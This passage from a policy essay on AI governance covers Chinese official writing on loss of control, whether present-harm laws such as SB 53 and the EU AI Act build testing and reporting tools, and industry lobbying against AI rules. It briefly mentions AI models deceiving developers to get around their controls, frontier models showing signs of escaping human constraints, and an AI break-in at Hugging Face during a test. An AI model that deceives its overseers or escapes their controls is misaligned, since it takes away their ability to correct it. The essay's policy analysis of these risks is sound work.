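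Chinese officials also discuss loss of control. By September, policymakers there were already preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Two months later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. 青原 wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

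The warning takes up one sentence, after longer passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay also criticizes some countries for treating too much of AI as a security matter and using export controls to break up the AI supply chain. It proposes that governments start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. An existential warning in an official journal makes it harder to argue that China would never discuss the danger, but it is not evidence that China would accept a halt, since the author also wants to leave industry room to experiment.

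### Whether near-term laws build useful tools

Some laws about present harms are much more likely than others to create testing, incident reporting and audits that also help against catastrophic risks.

California's chatbot law will make companies report how often they refer users to crisis services. This could help researchers who study suicide, but the law doesn't grant access to a model's internal workings. The EU's ban on nudification apps gives developers a reason to check whether users can get around a model's safeguards. Testers need similar skills to find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon. Detecting a model that hides its aims is harder, because it may produce nothing suspicious, whereas a fake nude is easy to recognise.

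The EU's duties for high-risk uses would help more, because they require record-keeping, technical documentation and human oversight. But they have been postponed, so few inspectors will get practice enforcing them before late 2027.

Laws written for catastrophic risk have gaps too. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a greatly increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Its clause on loss of control covers only incidents that kill or injure someone. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test and injured nobody, so it isn't clear that SB 53 would have required a report. A near-term law covering any serious security breach by an AI system might have been more useful here.

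A law is most likely to serve both aims if it applies to the model's developer and gives outsiders access before release. The British institute has this kind of access, and has applied its expertise to fraud and child abuse as well as loss of control. It could test the deception detector on a new model before the public used it, an opportunity that a rule about break reminders would not create.

### Whether existential language provokes opposition

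Companies and investors fought SB 1047 hard and have since prepared for larger political fights. García Martínez cites plans by two American political funds that want to unseat politicians they consider unfriendly to AI development to spend up to $200 million in total. In November 2025 one such fund, Leading the Future, chose as its first target Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act.

This is weak evidence that catastrophic framing attracts powerful opponents, because industry also lobbied against California's bill on children and chatbots. Much of its lobbying has no connection with any campaign, and companies would have had plenty to discuss with governments even if nobody had mentioned extinction. In Britain, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies in just over a year, compared with about one for ControlAI.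 The government's technology department heard from nearly nine industry voices for every one from outside industry.

A 2025 proposal by Republicans in the US Congress is a better test, because it would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws of every kind for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, abandoned a compromise because she thought it would leave children unprotected, and the Senate then removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Concern for children therefore helped keep California free to pass SB 53 a few months later.

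In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law that would replace them but leave child-safety rules in place. The order criticised a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which is clearly a near-term harm. The British institute had also dropped bias as a focus. Opponents seem to object most to laws that are expensive for companies or that belong to the other party's politics, and a near-term framing protects a law only if the law addresses a harm that both parties want to prevent.

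When companies adopt existential language themselves, a different danger is that governments may limit their liability in exchange for safety measures. After the leaders' statement in September, Brakel (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, welcomed the call for an international institution. He also noted that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed on-site inspectors, and warned governments not to give the companies a "liability shield" in return. If a legislature granted one to help prevent extinction, a family whose child had been harmed by a chatbot could lose its right to sue.

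Some opponents have changed their minds. Ro Khanna was one of the eight members of Congress who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024. Two years later, he was planning a federal bill to ban self-improving AI until safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for offenders, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).
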